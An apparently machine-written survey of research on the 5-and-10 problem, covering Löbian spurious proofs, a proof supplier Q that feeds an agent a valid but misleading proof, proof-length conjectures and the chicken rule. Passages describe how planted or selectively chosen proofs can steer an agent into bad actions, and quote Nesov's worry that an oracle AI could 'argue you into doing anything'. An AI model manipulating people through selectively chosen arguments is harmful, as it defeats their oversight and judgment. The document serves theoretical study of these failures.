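*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another LessWrong post, suggests there may be a sleight of hand in the claim that the agent will take the $5 if the misleading statement is provable. The post reads the claim in two ways. In the first, the agent stops at the first proof that favours either bill. It would then have to know that no proof favouring the $10 comes earlier, and it can't establish this by proving that provable statements never have shorter disproofs. In the second, the agent searches only for a proof of the misleading statement. The claim is then correct, but the agent is no longer looking for the best action. The post finds it unsurprising that an agent "hard-coded" to search for an arbitrary statement never gets more than $5.

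On the first reading, the objection is the same as Benson-Tilsen's reservation about his two steps, and it rules out applying the derivation to proof-based agents in general. It doesn't rule out the derivation for an agent that considers statements in a fixed, known order. The agent with the oracle doesn't need a theorem about shorter disproofs, because it asks about the misleading statement for the $10 before the natural one.

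The second reading is closer to the agent in *Embedded Agency*, though that agent accepts any proof that the $5 is better. It also has a time limit and a default action, so it can't run forever as the post's version might. Fallenstein had described almost the same design in 2013 as a more realistic alternative to maximising. Realistic agents usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best, but they might have a fallback action and depart from it only if they can prove, within a time limit, that some particular alternative yields more. Fallenstein called such agents "meliorizers". A meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback and the $5 as the alternative is open to the same misleading proof.

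So a careful designer might choose this rule, which even sounds cautious. The example is still contrived because it pairs the rule with a world in which the fallback is already the better action. If the fallback were the $5, the meliorizer would look for a proof that the $10 is better, and the natural proof would be enough. But a designer who knew in advance which action was better wouldn't need the agent to search. The charge that the example is rigged is therefore fair as a comment on how often to expect this failure, but it is a weak objection to the claim that the failure is possible.

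One commenter on the post described the 5-and-10 problem as a test for decision algorithms that isn't tied to any particular agent. In this test, one considers what an agent's reasoning could be like if it takes the $5. The commenter called a breakdown "not at all inevitable" and said that one usually has to change an algorithm before running the test, which amounts to breaking the algorithm on purpose to learn something. The commenter added that an agent's proof about its action is different from the action itself, since a program could contain an instruction to take the $10 upon proving that it takes the $5. The post's author replied that this missed the question, which was only about the Löbian step.

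Both seem to me to be right about different claims.

 

The example shows that there is no contradiction in an agent that uses a sound proof system and a sensible-looking rule, makes no reasoning mistakes, and still takes the worse action. The derivation gives no reason to think that every proof-based agent does this. The exhaustive agent of 2010, for example, takes the $10 if its length bound is large enough.

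Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can have this problem even if the possibility of hardware failure keeps it from being certain about itself. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a 5-and-10 problem can still have the usual difficulty within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would have to be insane to do so, and this expectation may be its only reason for going left.

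People have absurd expectations of this kind too. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might say they would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm because the expectation is about the worse option, so they still take the $10. The agent in *Embedded Agency* has its absurd expectation about the $10, so it takes the $5 and never gets evidence that the expectation is wrong.

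## The proof searcher that supplies only the misleading proof

The agents described so far search for proofs themselves. In March 2012, Slepnev's post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* split the job between two programs, one that finds a proof and one that checks the proof and acts on it. The checker makes no mistakes and the proof it receives is valid, yet the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Nesov and the commenter orthonormal had asked for a formal version of Fallenstein's observation that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and the post supplies one.

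Slepnev had raised a looser form of this worry in the discussion under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He remarked that the "mathematical intuition module" in Dai's algorithm could supply only true statements and still be "evil", since a true statement need not be provable. This left open whether a module that supplies only provable statements would be safe. The same discussion contains a suggestion for a more realistic agent, a "listener" that accepts proofs (by reading books on game theory, say) instead of looking for them. The 2012 agent is such a listener, and every statement it acts on is provable.

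### The agent and its adviser

The world program gives 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. The agent program A now takes an input P, which is supposed to be a proof, and a third program, Q, supplies P.

    U():
      if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
      otherwise return 10

    A(P):
      if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
        "A(Q())=a implies U()=u, and A(Q())≠a implies U() is at most u":
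          return a
      otherwise choose an action by some other method

The first half of the statement that A looks for gives the utility of action a, and the second half puts a ceiling on the utility of every other action. If "implies" had its everyday meaning, the two halves together would mean that no action is better than a. Nesov calls a statement of this form a "moral argument". To check P, the agent makes sure that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, then reads a and u off the last line.

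Slepnev left the last instruction of A open ("do whatever"). It could be the exhaustive search of 2010, which would take action 2 in this world if its length bound were large enough. The choice doesn't affect what follows, because the agent never reaches that instruction.

### How a proof can refer to itself

In Slepnev's first draft, which had no Q, U called A(P) for one particular proof P, and A checked whether P proved something about A(P). No such proof can exist. Its last line would be the statement about A(P), which contains the whole text of P, so P would have to contain a complete copy of itself plus some further symbols.

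Giving the proof a short name solves the problem, and quining depends on the same idea. Let Q be a program that takes no input and returns the proof. The proof can then end with a statement about A(Q()), and that statement stays the same length however long the proof is. In PA, "Q()" stands for the source code of Q, which is longer than three characters but can still be far shorter than the proof.

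Slepnev's Q is a brute-force search with a single target:

    Q():
      for every possible proof, one after another:
        if it proves X, return it

Here X is the statement "A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 implies U() is at most 5".

X mentions Q, and Q needs the text of X to search for it. Slepnev notes that the two definitions are mutually quined. Q first reconstructs its own source code, then writes out X with that code wherever X refers to Q, and then starts searching. A and U also refer to Q and to each other, and the same trick works for them. Kleene's second recursion theorem covers all such cases, because it guarantees that for anything a program can do with a piece of source code, there is a program that does it with its own. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) relies on this theorem for a UDT agent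 that receives a description of its own code as an input.

### Why the agent takes action 1

The derivation begins by supposing that X has a proof.

1. Q goes through all possible proofs and skips any that prove something else. After finitely many steps it reaches a proof of X and returns it.
2. A receives this proof as P. The proof is valid, and its last line has the form that A looks for, with 1 as the action and 5 as the utility. So A returns 1.
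3. Since A(Q())=1, U returns 5.
4. X is therefore true. Its first half holds because A(Q())=1 and U()=5. Its second half holds vacuously, because "A(Q())≠1" is false.
5. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what three short programs do if a certain proof exists. PA can carry out this reasoning from their source code, so PA proves "□X implies X".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
7. So X does have a proof. Q finds it, A returns 1, and U returns 5.

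Benson-Tilsen noted that "a proof exists" doesn't always imply "the agent finds that proof", since the agent may find a rival proof first. The inference is safe in this construction because Q looks for a proof of only one statement. A proof of anything else can't end the search, and PA can prove this without assuming anything about the order in which Q goes through proofs.

Unlike predictions about the exhaustive agent of 2010, the derivation also doesn't assume that PA is consistent, because PA proves what the agent does. Step 7 reasons outside PA about the actual run of the programs, but it only requires that the proof exists and that the programs follow their code.

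Q searches without a limit on proof length, so the programmer has no bound to choose. Löb's theorem guarantees that this search ends, although a search without a limit normally might not. If Q did have a limit, the outcome would depend on it, as in Slepnev's earlier puzzle. A length-limited version of the argument should work if the limit is generous, but if the limit is very small, Q would return no proof, and A would choose by its other method and might well take the 10.

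### Two true theorems

The proof that Q returns has no error in it, and neither does the natural argument for the other action. Call the natural statement Y: "A(Q())=2 implies U()=10, and A(Q())≠2 implies U() is at most 10". PA proves Y from the text of U alone, because U gives 10 for action 2 and never gives more than 10 for anything. Once A has returned 1, both statements are true:

| Statement | First half | Second half |
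|---|---|---|
| X, in favour of action 1 | true: A returns 1 and U returns 5 | vacuously true: A does return 1 |
| Y, in favour of action 2 | vacuously true: A doesn't return 2 | true: U returns 5, which is at most 10 |

So PA proves a statement of the required form for each action, and A would accept a proof of either. If the programmer replaced Q everywhere with a program that looks for a proof of the natural statement, the agent would take action 2 and receive 10, with the same proof checker, axioms and payoffs. The harm in Slepnev's example comes from which valid proof reaches the agent.

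One commenter on the post asked whether the example shows that the proof system can prove false statements and is therefore unsound. The second half of X is true, even though it seems to put action 2 at 5 or less and U makes that action worth 10. It is a material conditional, so it would be false only if A(Q()) returned something other than 1 while U returned more than 5, and A(Q()) returns 1. The commenter soon saw this, adding that the second half "can be made true simply by ensuring that A(Q())=1", and withdrew the comment.

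If A(Q()) is 1, U returns 5 and X is true. If A(Q()) is 2, U returns 10 and the second half of X is false. Given the text of U, then, X is equivalent to "A(Q()) returns 1". Although X is written as a comparison between actions, it is really a prediction of what the agent will do. The agent therefore resembles the puzzle program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. The equivalence also explains why a proof of X has to use the code of A and Q as well as that of U.

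*Spurious Counterfactuals*, an Alignment Forum entry, defines spurious counterfactuals as unduly low evaluations of an action that are "only provable because they are self-fulfilling". The second half of X fits this definition. It caps the utility of action 2 at half of what U would give for it, and the cap is provable only because the agent acts on the proof.

### Nesov's diagnosis

Nesov traced the danger to the fact that Q accepts only a spurious argument and A acts on whatever Q finds. Together these guarantee that the spurious argument is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable.

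Removing the two features one at a time shows that both matter. Suppose first that A ignored the proof it received and always returned 2. If X had a proof, Q would return it, A would return 2, U would return 10, and X would be false. The same reasoning works inside PA, so a proof of X would lead to a contradiction in PA. So if PA is consistent, X has no proof and Q searches forever. X is provable in the original setup only because A acts on the proof it receives.

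Suppose the obedient agent uses, instead of Q, a searcher that returns the first proof it finds in favour of any action. "X is provable" then no longer implies that the agent receives a proof of X, because the searcher may find the natural argument for action 2 first. Step 1 of the derivation therefore fails, and the derivation no longer establishes "□X implies X", which Löb's theorem requires. In Slepnev's world the natural argument is very short, so a searcher that tries short proofs first would probably return it, and the agent would take the 10.

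Nesov compared the behaviour of Q to "motivated skepticism", the human habit of looking for faults only in arguments whose conclusions one dislikes. The comparison is good up to a point. A person who dismisses every sound argument for one view may be left with only bad arguments for the other. Q likewise discards all the natural proofs, none of which favours action 1. But as Nesov pointed out, Q doesn't search forever. It finds a proof favouring action 1, and that proof exists because Q doesn't stop at any other.

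He also called the result "a whole new level of Oracle AI unsafety". An oracle AI is a hypothetical system that only answers questions. He wrote that if you take what it says seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

### How far the claim about arbitrary actions goes

Slepnev made a similar claim in the post, that valid mathematical arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions. His own example doesn't quite test this, because U has only two outcomes and the agent gets 10 for everything except action 1. Suppose instead that action 1 brings 5, action 2 brings 10 and action 3 brings 0. Write a new searcher, Q3, whose only target is this statement:

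*"A(Q3())=3 implies U()=0, and A(Q3())≠3 implies U() is at most 0."*

Q3 now replaces Q throughout A and U. If the new statement has a proof, Q3 returns it. A verifies the proof and returns 3, so U returns 0. The first half of the statement is then true, and the second half is vacuously true. PA can prove from the code that the statement is true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement. The agent therefore takes the worst available action because it has a valid proof that no other action is better.

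The derivation doesn't compare the three utilities. It requires only that PA can prove from U what utility the chosen action yields, so Slepnev's claim holds for every action that meets this condition, including the best one. The theorem that the agent takes action 1 doesn't contradict the theorem that it takes action 3, because they are about different agents. The first agent gets its proofs from Q and the second from Q3.

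The searcher's designer can choose which action the agent takes, but has to be right about what that action brings. Suppose the searcher looked for a proof that action 1 brings 7 and that nothing else brings more than 7. If there were such a proof, A would return 1, U would return 5, and the first half of the claim would be false. PA could prove that too, so if PA is consistent, it can't prove the claim, and the agent waits forever. Only the statement about the alternatives can mislead, and the agent never takes them, so nothing it experiences will reveal the mistake.

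### What a valid proof doesn't guarantee

Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't use just any proof searcher or mathematical intuition module, even if it is certain to return only valid arguments. This answers the question left over from 2010, because a module can supply only provable statements and still be "evil" in Slepnev's sense. Someone in the 2010 discussion had already given up on the idea of such a module, arguing that a proof of its good behaviour would need too many assumptions that real mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy. The 2012 example shows that the agent would at least need to assume that the module doesn't select its proofs by their conclusions.

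The searchers in Slepnev's earlier models were, as he puts it, well-behaved by construction. With a large enough length bound, the exhaustive agent of 2010 would find a proof that action 2 brings 10, and would choose it over action 1 even if it also found a proof that action 1 brings 5. The agent of 2012 sees only one proof, so it has nothing to compare it with, and checking that proof more carefully wouldn't supply the missing comparison.

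Slepnev calls Q malicious, but he warns that a badly behaved searcher can also arise by accident, in worlds where the misleading proof is shorter than the natural one.

Some years later, another commenter objected that A isn't a UDT agent, because UDT is supposed to find the policy that leads to the highest utility and nothing guarantees that A does so. Slepnev had partly conceded this by calling his agent only "UDT-ish". The commenter also argued that a valid proof can show an action to be best only when logic has already excluded all the others, so that any choice comes out as optimal simply because the agent made it. This isn't true of all such proofs. The proof of Y relies only on the text of U, and it would support action 2 even if we knew nothing about what A will do. It doesn't exclude action 1, and an agent that received it would be right to act on it. The objection does fit the proof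 of X, which can be derived in PA only by reasoning about what A does with that proof.

### A faster searcher

As written, Q is impractically slow because it goes through all proofs in order, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with proof length. In the comments, Slepnev asked whether a "Henkin-style" version of Q could construct the self-referential proof quickly and directly, perhaps by following the steps of Löb's theorem. The name refers to Henkin's question about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Slepnev had first tried to build Q this way and failed, but he thought it might still be possible.

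A commenter called gRR replied with a sketch in which Q returns a text made of three parts:

1. a proof that if the text returned by Q is a valid proof of X, then X is true;
2. a proof that the text returned by Q is a valid proof of X;
3. X itself.

The first part is straightforward, since it only describes how A and U behave when A receives a valid proof of X. The third follows from the other two in a single step. The second part is difficult because it has to prove that a text containing the second part itself is valid. gRR proposed to fill it with the general argument that a valid proof of "B implies C", followed by a valid proof of B, followed by C, is a valid proof. This is correct, but it assumes that both smaller proofs are valid, and one of them is the second part. PA could verify the whole text line by line, but the record of that check would be longer than the text and so couldn't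 fit inside it. Slepnev's draft without Q failed for much the same reason. gRR offered the sketch with a "maybe", and it is incomplete as it stands.

There does seem to be a way around the circle, which is to keep the slow search as a backup:

    Q():
      write out a candidate proof of X
      if the candidate is a valid proof of X, return it
      otherwise go through all possible proofs until one proves X, and return that

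If X has any proof, this version of Q returns a proof of X, even if the candidate is invalid. PA can prove this from Q's code, so "□X implies X" has a fairly short proof that doesn't assume the candidate is valid. The candidate can therefore consist of this short proof followed by the steps of Löb's theorem, which end in X. Since each step is valid in PA, the candidate passes the check and Q returns it without running the backup search.

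A blind search for a proof as long as the one in Slepnev's earlier puzzle is infeasible, but a program with the steps built in could write out such a proof and check it on an ordinary computer. If the proof of X is about as long, the agent can lose its 5 without idealised computing power.

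## Decision problems in which the misleading proof is the shorter one

Slepnev warned that an ordinary searcher, unlike Q, could mislead an agent by accident. His example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds one step to the world program:

    U():
      if A() = 1, return 5
      otherwise run a long computation, then return 10

The natural argument for action 2 now has to show that the computation finishes and that U then returns 10. Unless there is a shortcut, this takes a proof about as long as the computation. The misleading argument for action 1 stays the same length because it doesn't use the second branch. It shows that the agent returns 1, which makes "A()≠1 implies U() is at most 5" vacuously true.

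A short misleading proof does harm only if the search order favours it. Slepnev imagined a designer who makes the "innocuous design decision" to start with the actions that probably have shorter proofs. The agent then looks first for an argument for action 1, and turns to action 2 only if it finds none. Let M be the statement "A()=1 implies U()=5, and A()≠1 implies U() is at most 5". If M has a proof within the search limit, the agent finds an argument for action 1 before looking for one for action 2, so it returns 1, U returns 5, and M is true. PA can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem M is provable if the limit is large enough, and the agent takes the 5.

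This derivation would also work without the long computation. The computation only gives the designer a reason to start with action 1, and the harm comes from starting there.

Slepnev also considered a variant in which U returns 0 instead of 10 at the end of the long computation. Action 1 is now better, and the agent takes it, but possibly because of the same misleading proof, which holds whatever the second branch returns. In that case, the agent chooses correctly without having worked out what action 2 would lead to.

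### Can a world program put the misleading proof first?

An agent that starts with action 1 has a built-in bias. An agent without this bias could go through all proofs in order of length and act on the first moral argument it finds, for any action. The commenter orthonormal asked whether someone could write U so that this agent finds a chosen misleading proof first. Slepnev said he didn't know.

The obstacle is the step from "M is provable" to "the agent returns 1", which fails if an argument for another action has a shorter proof. There is no obvious short proof in PA that no such argument has a shorter proof, for the same reasons that the exhaustive agent can't predict its own choice.

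The commenter gRR tried to get around the obstacle by having U search for proofs as well. In the first version, U searches for a proof of M up to some large length N and, if it finds one, returns 5 for action 1. Slepnev objected that A might still find a different proof earlier, so nothing establishes "□M implies M". The objection is right because this U returns 10 for action 2 whether or not it finds a proof of M, which makes the natural argument for action 2 short.

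gRR next made U punish rival arguments. If U finds a proof that action a brings u and that nothing else brings more, it returns u−1 if the agent takes a and u+1 if it doesn't, so the argument is false either way. If PA is sound, U never finds such a proof. gRR expected any argument for action 2 to need a proof longer than N, while the length of the proof of M wouldn't depend on N. Slepnev replied that A can't use this reasoning, since it assumes that PA is sound. gRR tried to remove the assumption, at one point by inferring "P is provable" from "it is provable that P is provable", which PA can't do in general, and then withdrew the attempt. Slepnev thought the proof was "missing a compelling internal idea" and that rearranging symbols wouldn't supply it.

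A third version made the Löbian step easy. U first searches only for a proof of M. If it finds one, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else, which makes M true. So PA proves "□M implies M" from the text of U, and therefore proves M by Löb's theorem. gRR then saw that this version was flawed because the derivation doesn't depend on A. M is provable whichever agent faces this U, so U always stops at its first search and returns 0 for action 2. No agent can get the 10 that appears in the code, so action 1 is the best choice available.

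### The last attempt

In the final version, U uses a stronger system than A does, namely PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent":

    U():
      if a proof of length at most N in the stronger system proves "A() = 1":
        return 5 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
      if A() = 2, return 10
      otherwise return 0

A still searches through proofs in PA by length and acts on the first moral argument. gRR claimed that A returns 1 if PA is consistent, and gave a derivation in eleven steps. It relies on two statements, which I will call S and R here only in the sense of labels:

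- S: for some number u, A()=1 implies U()=u, and A()≠1 implies U() is less than u.
- R: for some action a other than 1 and some number u, A()=a implies U()=u, and A()≠a implies U() is at most u.

Suppose the stronger system proves "A()=1". Then U returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for every other action, so S holds. By step 2 of the derivation, S implies "not R". PA would then refute R and, if consistent, couldn't also prove it, so the agent could find no argument for any action except 1 and would return 1. Löb's theorem would then give a proof of "A()=1" in the stronger system.

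Slepnev asked why step 2 should hold. S and R are both true whatever the two programs return, since some u always fits, so S can't exclude R. If A returns 2 and U returns 0, S is true with u=1, and R is true with a=2 and u=0. In the outcome that gRR wanted, A returns 1 and U returns 5. S is then true with u=5, and R is true with a=2 and u=5, because "A()=2 implies U()=5" is vacuously true and U returns at most 5.

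Without step 2, the derivation fails, although A might still return 1 for some other reason. gRR didn't reply to Slepnev's doubt, and nobody in the discussion repaired the argument. orthonormal still credited gRR with proving that a malicious game can mislead an agent whose proof searcher works properly, but the derivation doesn't support this claim and leaves orthonormal's question open.

### Proofs planted by an opponent

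orthonormal's interest in the question came from an imagined tournament in which programs read each other's source code before they play. A programmer who knew an agent's code in advance might write an opponent that exploits it. The opponent's code would lead the agent's search quickly to a statement such as "if I don't take action a, I get −1,000", and would make the natural arguments hard to reach. orthonormal called this highly speculative. The agent orthonormal had in mind searches selectively, like a chess program, and can follow a promising line into a trap. For an agent that checks every proof up to length N, orthonormal had no strong intuition about how the trick would work.

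Nesov doubted that anyone could plant such a proof, since it would have to describe what the agent does after reading it. Slepnev's Q avoided this problem, and Nesov then conceded that orthonormal had been right. But the concession applies to agents that accept proofs from others. An agent that searches for proofs itself doesn't need to treat anything in its opponent's code as a proof.

The most damaging attack would make the agent cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma while the opponent defects. Suppose the agent gets $10 if both cooperate, $1 if both defect, $11 if it alone defects and $0 if it alone cooperates. orthonormal couldn't see how to exploit an agent that proves only what its opponent will do and then looks up its own payoff. This is because soundness guarantees that whatever the agent proves about the action it takes is true. If it cooperated while the opponent defected, it must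 have valued cooperating at $0. Its proof about defecting could be spurious, but it could only conclude that the opponent cooperates or that the opponent defects, so the agent would have valued defecting at $11 or $1. Both are more than $0, so the agent would have defected instead.

This agent can still do badly in other decision problems. It may defect against its own copy because it has proved "if I cooperate, the other defects", or take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because it has proved "if I take one box, that box is empty".

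### Proof length as a test

Perhaps an agent could use proof lengths to recognise misleading statements. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed a test for silly conditionals. In the exact version of this test, "P implies Q" is silly if either "not P" or Q has a strictly shorter proof than "P implies Q". The natural statements in Newcomb's problem are not silly by this test, because their proofs take a few lines and a proof of what the exhaustive agent does is enormous.

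A simple example supports Slepnev's objection that proof lengths depend on the formal system. Adding a theorem of PA to the axioms gives that theorem a one-line proof without changing which statements are provable. The test can therefore give different results in two systems that have the same theorems.

Scott Garrabrant later made a related conjecture at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit. Under this conjecture, Q is a legitimate consequence of supposing P if the shortest proof of "P implies Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "P implies not Q". Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. "Legitimate" stands for an intuition that nobody has defined, and "much shorter" can mean half as long. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but many attempts to refute it failed, and they nicknamed it "the Trolljecture".

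Slepnev's long computation isn't a counterexample to the conjecture. The short proof there shows that A returns 1. A few more lines then prove "A()≠1 implies U() is at most 5", and a few different lines prove "A()≠1 implies U()=10". Any refutation of the "if" part proves both conditionals at about the same length, so the conjecture doesn't apply. A counterexample needs a short misleading proof about an action that PA can't quickly show the agent won't take.

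### A world that depends on the consistency of arithmetic

Sam Eisenstat found one, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* sets out in two short programs:

    U():
      if A() = 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
      otherwise return 5

    A():
      if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", return 1
      otherwise return 2

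Both programs are idealised, since no ordinary program can settle in general what PA proves. PA is in fact consistent, so action 1 seems to be worth 10. Yet PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0". Call this statement Z. Eisenstat derived it from Gödel's result about consistency, but it also follows from Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose that Z is provable, and that A returns 1.
2. A returns 1 only if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10". So PA does prove this.
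3. PA can verify that proof and read A's code, so PA also proves "A()=1".
4. PA therefore proves U()=10. From Z, it also proves U()=0. So PA is inconsistent.
5. If PA is inconsistent and A returns 1, U returns 0.
6. So if Z is provable, then A()=1 implies U()=0, which is Z. PA can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves Z.

Since Z is true and PA is consistent, A doesn't return 1. It returns 2 and receives 5.

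PA doesn't prove the opposite statement, "A()=1 implies U()≠0". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so A's search would succeed, A would return 1 and U would return 0. PA can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency. So Z has a proof and its opposite has none, which is the largest possible difference in proof length. Garrabrant's conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

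Z is misleading, but it isn't spurious in the sense of the earlier examples, because PA can't prove that A doesn't return 1. Eisenstat located the fault in step 2, which reasons from the action back to the proof search that caused it. This reasoning is logically valid, but supposing a different action normally means changing the action and following its effects while leaving its causes fixed.

If A examines only proofs of length at most n, both Z and "A()=1 implies U()=10" are provable, so the comparison is no longer between a proof and no proof at all. The length of Z's proof grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. The other statement can be proved by running the agent and finding that it doesn't return 1, but every proof of it is longer than n. The counterexample therefore also defeats the earlier test for silly conditionals. Z passes that test because its proof is much shorter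 than any refutation of "A()=1", while the statement that gives the intuitive value of 10 is proved through such a refutation.

### Is the agent's expectation really wrong?

*Troll Bridge* retells the example as a story. An agent can cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it doesn't cross. *Troll Bridge* accepts this as reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since the agent can't prove that its logic is consistent, but objects that the agent should be unsure what would happen and instead reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

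One commenter thought the reasoning was sane if rephrased: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and had better not cross. The reply compared this to chess, where a player judging a move has to work out what follows from it without assuming that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player may avoid a move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. This seems a good answer to the question of what would follow from crossing, but it doesn't give the agent a proof that crossing is safe.

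### Measuring lengths from an impossible supposition

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by adding the supposed action to the axioms, together with facts such as the consistency of PA. The combined axioms may contradict each other, but a contradiction that takes a long proof to reach needn't spoil the short ones. If d(Q) is the length of the shortest proof of Q from these axioms, the proposal gives Q the value

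    d(not Q) / (d(not Q) + d(Q))

For example, if Q has a proof of 100 symbols and "not Q" needs 9,900, Q gets a value of 0.99. In Eisenstat's problem, U()=10 follows from the axioms "A()=1" and "PA is consistent" in a few lines, directly from the text of U. A proof of U()=0 has to use Gödel's theorem and should be much longer. So U()=10 gets a value near 1, which is the intuitive answer.

Slepnev's objection about changing the system also applies here. A commenter noted that the contradiction is much easier to reach for someone who has already added Gödel's theorem to the axioms. The intuitive answer then has less of an advantage, even though the agent and its world are the same.

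Eisenstat found a counterexample to a stronger version of the proposal, which adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. It uses a mathematical statement H that has no short proof or refutation. Action a yields 10 if H is true and 0 if H is false, and any other action yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a yields 10, so it takes another action. If it had taken a, there would have been a short proof that a yields 10, and since PA is sound, a would have yielded 10. This argument is very short and works even if H is false, in which case a would have yielded 0.

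A commenter replied that the conclusion didn't seem wrong, because it came only from reasoning backward from the agent's action to the mathematical facts that must have led to it. The commenter then noticed that this kind of inference had broken the original conjecture, but still thought the revised version was the best candidate. Some backward reasoning seems necessary for an agent to recognise that its choice is correlated with that of a different program that relies on the same facts. The post now has a note that its conjecture fails.

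*Counterfactual Induction* builds counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Eisenstat was pessimistic about the general approach. In the discussion of *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, he said that his second counterexample was not deep, because it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. He also doubted that mathematical facts have a natural order. It seemed absurd to him that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

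## The agent that does whatever it is proved not to do

Tests based on proof length are meant to recognise misleading statements once the agent has found them. In December 2011, Slepnev and Nesov had instead sought to stop PA from proving such statements. A spurious proof usually starts by showing that the agent doesn't take some action. Their agent takes an action as soon as PA proves that it won't. A proof that the agent won't take an action would therefore have a false conclusion, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists, and the spurious statements that depend on one aren't provable either.

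### The agent with an oracle

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* can consult an idealised device that says whether any given program ever stops. It uses this device only to ask what is provable. A program that goes through all proofs looking for one particular statement stops exactly when that statement has a proof, so a halting oracle also serves as a provability oracle. In outline:

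    A():
      for each action a:
        if PA proves "A()≠a", return a
      for each action a:
        find some u such that PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        if there is no such u, give up
      return the action with the highest u

Slepnev called the first instruction "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. People now usually call this instruction the chicken rule.

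One reader doubted that the oracle could answer questions about this agent, since a halting oracle covers only ordinary programs and the agent calls the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks the oracle whether a search for a proof stops, and that search is an ordinary program even if the statement it looks for mentions the oracle. PA needs some axioms about the oracle's behavior, but he thought it was enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

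### The two lemmas

The proof that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem rests on two lemmas.

*Lemma 1. PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1000".* Both of these natural statements follow from the text of U alone.

*Lemma 2. PA proves no other utility for either action.* Suppose PA also proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". Together with Lemma 1, this implies that if A returns 1, then 42 equals 1,000,000, so PA would prove "A()≠1". The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved a false statement. The same argument works for action 2.

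So if PA is sound, the chicken rule never applies. The agent then looks for utilities, finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and takes one box. The order in which it finds proofs doesn't matter, because each action has only one provable value. Slepnev said the argument carries over easily to many other toy problems, including the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents.

The first version of Lemma 2 claimed that the agent's response would make PA inconsistent. A reader named Misha pointed out that it would only make PA unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. The original claim does hold for the action that the agent checks first. Suppose the agent checks action 1 first and PA proves "A()≠1". PA can also prove that this proof exists and that the agent responds to it by taking action 1, so it proves "A()=1", which is a contradiction. Assuming that PA is consistent is therefore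 enough to rule out a proof of "A()≠1".

Now suppose PA proves "A()≠2", where action 2 comes second. The agent will return 2 unless it has already returned 1. To prove "A()=2", PA would have to prove that it has no proof of "A()≠1". But a system that proves it lacks a proof of something has proved its own consistency, which PA can't do if it is consistent. So PA ends up with a false theorem but no contradiction. A false theorem of this kind can cost the agent money. Suppose the agent instead used PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, but it would prove that the agent returns 1 and hence that it doesn't return 2. The agent would then return 2, taking both boxes and getting $1,000.

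### What the agent can't know about itself

The chicken rule blocks the derivation in the 5-and-10 problem. As before, if "A()=5" is provable, so is "A()≠10". But if the agent checks the $10 first, a proof of "A()≠10" now makes it take the $10. We can therefore no longer derive in PA that the agent takes the $5 if it is provable that it does, which is the premise Löb's theorem requires.

The drawback is that PA can't prove what the agent does. A proof of "A()=1" would extend to a proof of "A()≠2", which Lemma 2 rules out. Slepnev's 2010 agent also couldn't find a proof of its own action, but only because that proof was longer than its bound, whereas for this agent no proof of any length exists. The agent's run can't be traced step by step in PA, because PA can't prove all the oracle's answers.

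Someone outside the system can still predict the agent. In the discussion, one commenter objected that the two lemmas prove "A()=1", which implies "A()≠2", so the agent ought to take both boxes. The reply was that the lemmas use the soundness of PA, which PA can't prove, so the argument needs a stronger system (ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is probably strong enough). The agent's code refers only to proofs in PA. If a programmer wrote ZFC into the code instead, the prediction would depend on the soundness of ZFC.

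Slepnev valued the result because it gave him a definition of the best action that didn't depend on a length bound. If PA proves that some action is optimal, the agent takes it. Nesov at first saw more in the result, because PA can't refute any action. The axioms therefore stay consistent if you add "A()=a" for any one a, which gives each action its own coherent hypothetical world. He soon found this less interesting than he had hoped. You could get the same effect by replacing the agent everywhere with an equivalent program whose output PA can't determine, but that requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, which is the problem the proofs were supposed to solve.

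### Where the rule came from

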